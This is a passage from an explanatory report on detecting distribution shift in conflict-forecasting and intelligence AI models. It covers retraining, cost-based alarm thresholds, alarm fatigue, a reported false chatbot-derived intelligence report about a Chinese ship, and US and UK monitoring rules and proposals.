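The outdated figure is a better guess than a new estimate based on fewer than 21 independent outcomes. Six weeks of one war supply far fewer than that, because each week depends on the last. Even with six independent outcomes, the best weighted average of the two estimates would give the new one a weight of only about 22%. A real model has to estimate the effects of dozens of inputs, which takes far more data than estimating one percentage.

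Crisis data also overrepresent fighting. Suppose fighting occurs in 2% of ordinary cases but in 30% of the cases a team uses for retraining. If nothing else differs, the new model multiplies every country's odds of fighting by 21, and a country with a true risk of 1% gets a forecast of about 17.5%. The team can correct for this if it knows the ordinary rate, but that rate may be what has changed.

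Many inputs move together in a crisis. Oil prices, news coverage and sanctions may all jump after the first strikes, and a model trained mainly on those weeks could use the consequences of war to predict its onset. If the model forecasts six months ahead, the outcomes for those weeks won't be known yet.

A crisis can also end soon after the team retrains the model. In the second VIEWS competition, the benchmark that repeated each country's latest monthly death toll did very badly for 2023, probably because a crisis ended soon after that month.

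DataEval recommends adding new cases with known outcomes to the training set, which is safer than replacing the old ones. It also recommends labeling the least familiar cases first. This finds new information quickly but overrepresents unusual cases. In DataEval's tests on choosing training images, a mix of typical and unusual images gave the most consistent improvement.

Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a faster approach, retraining and reweighting models overnight under human supervision. This could work for models that rank reports, since analysts can judge hundreds of reports a day, but a conflict model usually has no new outcomes to learn from by morning. In either case, the old model should keep running alongside the new one until later outcomes, including those from quiet countries, show which is better. The team should also keep the old reference data, because a detector that compares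 new cases with the latest training set will stop raising alarms after retraining even if the forecasts are no better.

### Setting thresholds by cost

Whether an alarm deserves a check depends on the price of checking and the price of missing a failure. Let c be the cost of a check, L the loss from a missed failure, s the chance that the check would catch the failure in time, and p the probability that the model really is failing. The check pays when

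p > c / (sL)

If running a check means a loss of 2 units, missing a failure means a loss of 100, and the check is certain to catch a failure, then the check is worth running when the probability of failure is above 2%. If the check catches only half of failures, that threshold rises to 4%.

A monthly drift detector easily passes this test if one in five of its alarms is real. The novelty detector for an agency with 100,000 daily reports would narrowly fail, because only 1.8% of its flags were correct.

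The same costs determine how sensitive the detector should be. If a model fails once in five years, the chance of a failure in any given month is about 1.7% before anyone looks at the detector. Evidence only 1.2 times as likely under a failure as in normal conditions would raise this to 2%, which is enough to justify a check. The team should therefore check in most months that look even slightly odd. If failures came once in four years, it should check every month without waiting for an alarm.

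A stronger response to an alarm needs stronger evidence that the model is failing. If failure would cause a loss (L) of 100 units, and retraining costs 40 units and would prevent the whole loss, retraining is worthwhile only when the probability of failure exceeds 40%. If that probability is now 20%, a 2-unit check that would move it to either 5% or 60% is well worth doing first. Nobody can accurately estimate the loss from a missed war, so a team should also test whether its decision would change if L were ten times larger or smaller.

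### False alarms and analysts' trust

People who receive many false alarms tend to answer later ones slowly or not at all, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. It is familiar in hospitals, but there is little public evidence about intelligence analysts, so it is uncertain how much it affects them. Psychologists have found that many people respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be real.

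Suppose a model fails once in five years. Detector A catches 80% of failures in the month they occur and has a 5% false alarm rate. Detector B catches 60% and has a 1% false alarm rate.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in five years | 2.95 | 0.59 |
| True alarms in five years | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 21% | 50% |
| Failures caught if analysts check every alarm | 0.80 | 0.60 |
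| Failures caught if analysts check only that share | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Detector A is better in theory, but analysts who stop trusting it would catch more failures with detector B. Under the cost rule, analysts should still check every alarm from either detector. A short compulsory first check and grouping repeated alarms from the same cause would help. The team should also log what each check found, so that analysts know what share of alarms are real instead of guessing from the false alarms they remember.

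Brookings' *Uncomfortable ground truths* warns of the opposite danger, that senior national security leaders may rely too heavily on predictions of human behaviour without understanding their limits.

### Telling decision-makers

A forecast with an active alarm needs a label that stays attached when somebody copies the number into a briefing. A useful label shows what is unfamiliar, the analyst's own estimate beside the model's, and when the team will review the forecast. An official can't act on a label that only reads "The model may be less reliable."

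The label should also separate likelihood from confidence. Otherwise, officials may mistake low confidence in the model for a high likelihood of war. A drift alarm lowers confidence in a 10% forecast, but it is no reason to change the figure to 5% or 20%. American intelligence analysts already have to keep likelihood and confidence separate under the analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

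Unfamiliar activity can be harmless. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, argues that strategic stability may depend on understanding keeping pace with warning. Its example is China's May 2024 exercises around Taiwan, which brought significant air and naval activity and put governments in the region on watch for escalation. A detector could reasonably flag such activity, but the flag would not show whether it was a drill or preparation for an attack.

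Balakrishnan and colleagues see a risk that officials who receive a warning early may decide it can wait. Stating the last date on which a response would still help might reduce that risk.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

An unchecked output can reach military operations within a few steps. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

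Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's account, reports that a special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found the error.

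The story rests on unnamed sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false". The retellings differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst combined the secret and public information. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

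Distribution shift is not named as the cause in any of these accounts. A chatbot can misread an ordinary manifest, and a drift test on its inputs would not detect the misreading. The second use of AI probably made the error harder to spot, because the standard format made the claim look like any other finding. The more relevant safeguard is to have a person compare the main claim with the original source before release. If that comparison counts as a loss of 2 units and a clash with China as a loss of 100,000, the comparison is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 0.002%, which in practice means checking every such report.

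One source told CNN that similar inventions had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, and some intelligence officials said that the rapid adoption of AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. That pressure makes checking feel more burdensome to analysts without making mistakes any less harmful.

### Official rules on monitoring

According to the experts in CNN's report, US agencies use different AI tools under different orders, with no single standard for verifying the results. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to give its three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every classification level.

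The Pentagon has recognised the problem of drift for years. *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), a set of slides from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), stated that data drift will degrade performance and that adversaries will adapt to a system's weaknesses. The slides left open which interventions suit which circumstances. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) divided testing into four parts, covering the model, its integration with other systems, its use by people, and its performance in realistic missions against realistic adversaries. A drift detector needs at least the tests of the model and of its use by people, because an alarm offers no protection if analysts ignore it.

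CDAO's self-assessment questions cover whether a programme has tools for continuous monitoring and clear indicators for retiring a system. They encourage monitoring but don't require anyone to test for distribution shift or to act on an alarm by a deadline. Suitable monitoring tools exist, including DataEval, which works with the other software in the Pentagon's AI testing programme.

Binding rules are harder to compare. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, concerns autonomy in weapons, so it doesn't cover models that forecast wars or rank reports. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a broader directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024, but GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is outside the ministry. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which covers how to communicate uncertainty in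 intelligence that draws on AI, but the report isn't binding. It is unclear whether either country requires shift detection for forecasting models, and some internal rules are probably secret.

### The 2025 proposals for Britain and the United States

Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote their 2025 proposals for two research bodies, the American Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and CETaS, the security centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They want the two countries' intelligence services to build AI for strategic warning in three phases:

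1. Collect conflict data to shared standards, fill the gaps and label past triggers and tipping points.
2. Run many separate models, from outside suppliers' models of public data to government models of top secret data, and have analysts compare the results.
3. Build one simulation that runs thousands of possible paths to conflict.

They estimate that the first phase could need 40 to 300 people and $10–60 million a year, and the second 1,200 to 1,300 people and $240–460 million. They recommend launching the effort on a large scale, sharing it among allies, keeping people and machines working together under strict safeguards, and persuading policymakers to use the extra warning time.

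The second phase would help most when a detector raises an alarm. Each model would come with a document stating its assumptions and limits, and an analyst would treat its output as one data point rather than a finished assessment. If one model failed, the analyst could turn to others. But this protection depends on the models having different inputs, since a fault in ACLED's data would affect every model that uses that data.

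The proposals include performance measures for each model and a continuing search for trends that challenge accepted warning signs. They include no test for distribution shift and no plan for who should respond to an alarm. They also allow second-phase models to be inaccurate as long as they provoke thought. That may be reasonable for brainstorming, but a team can't tell when a model has become unfit for use until someone decides how accurate it must be.

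The proposals suggest validating the models by asking whether each could have predicted Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the Arab Spring from the information analysts had at the time. A model that predicted disaster every month would pass this test, because it doesn't penalize false alarms. The test suggested for the third phase is better because it also includes conflicts that never broke out, and it is just as necessary for the second-phase models.
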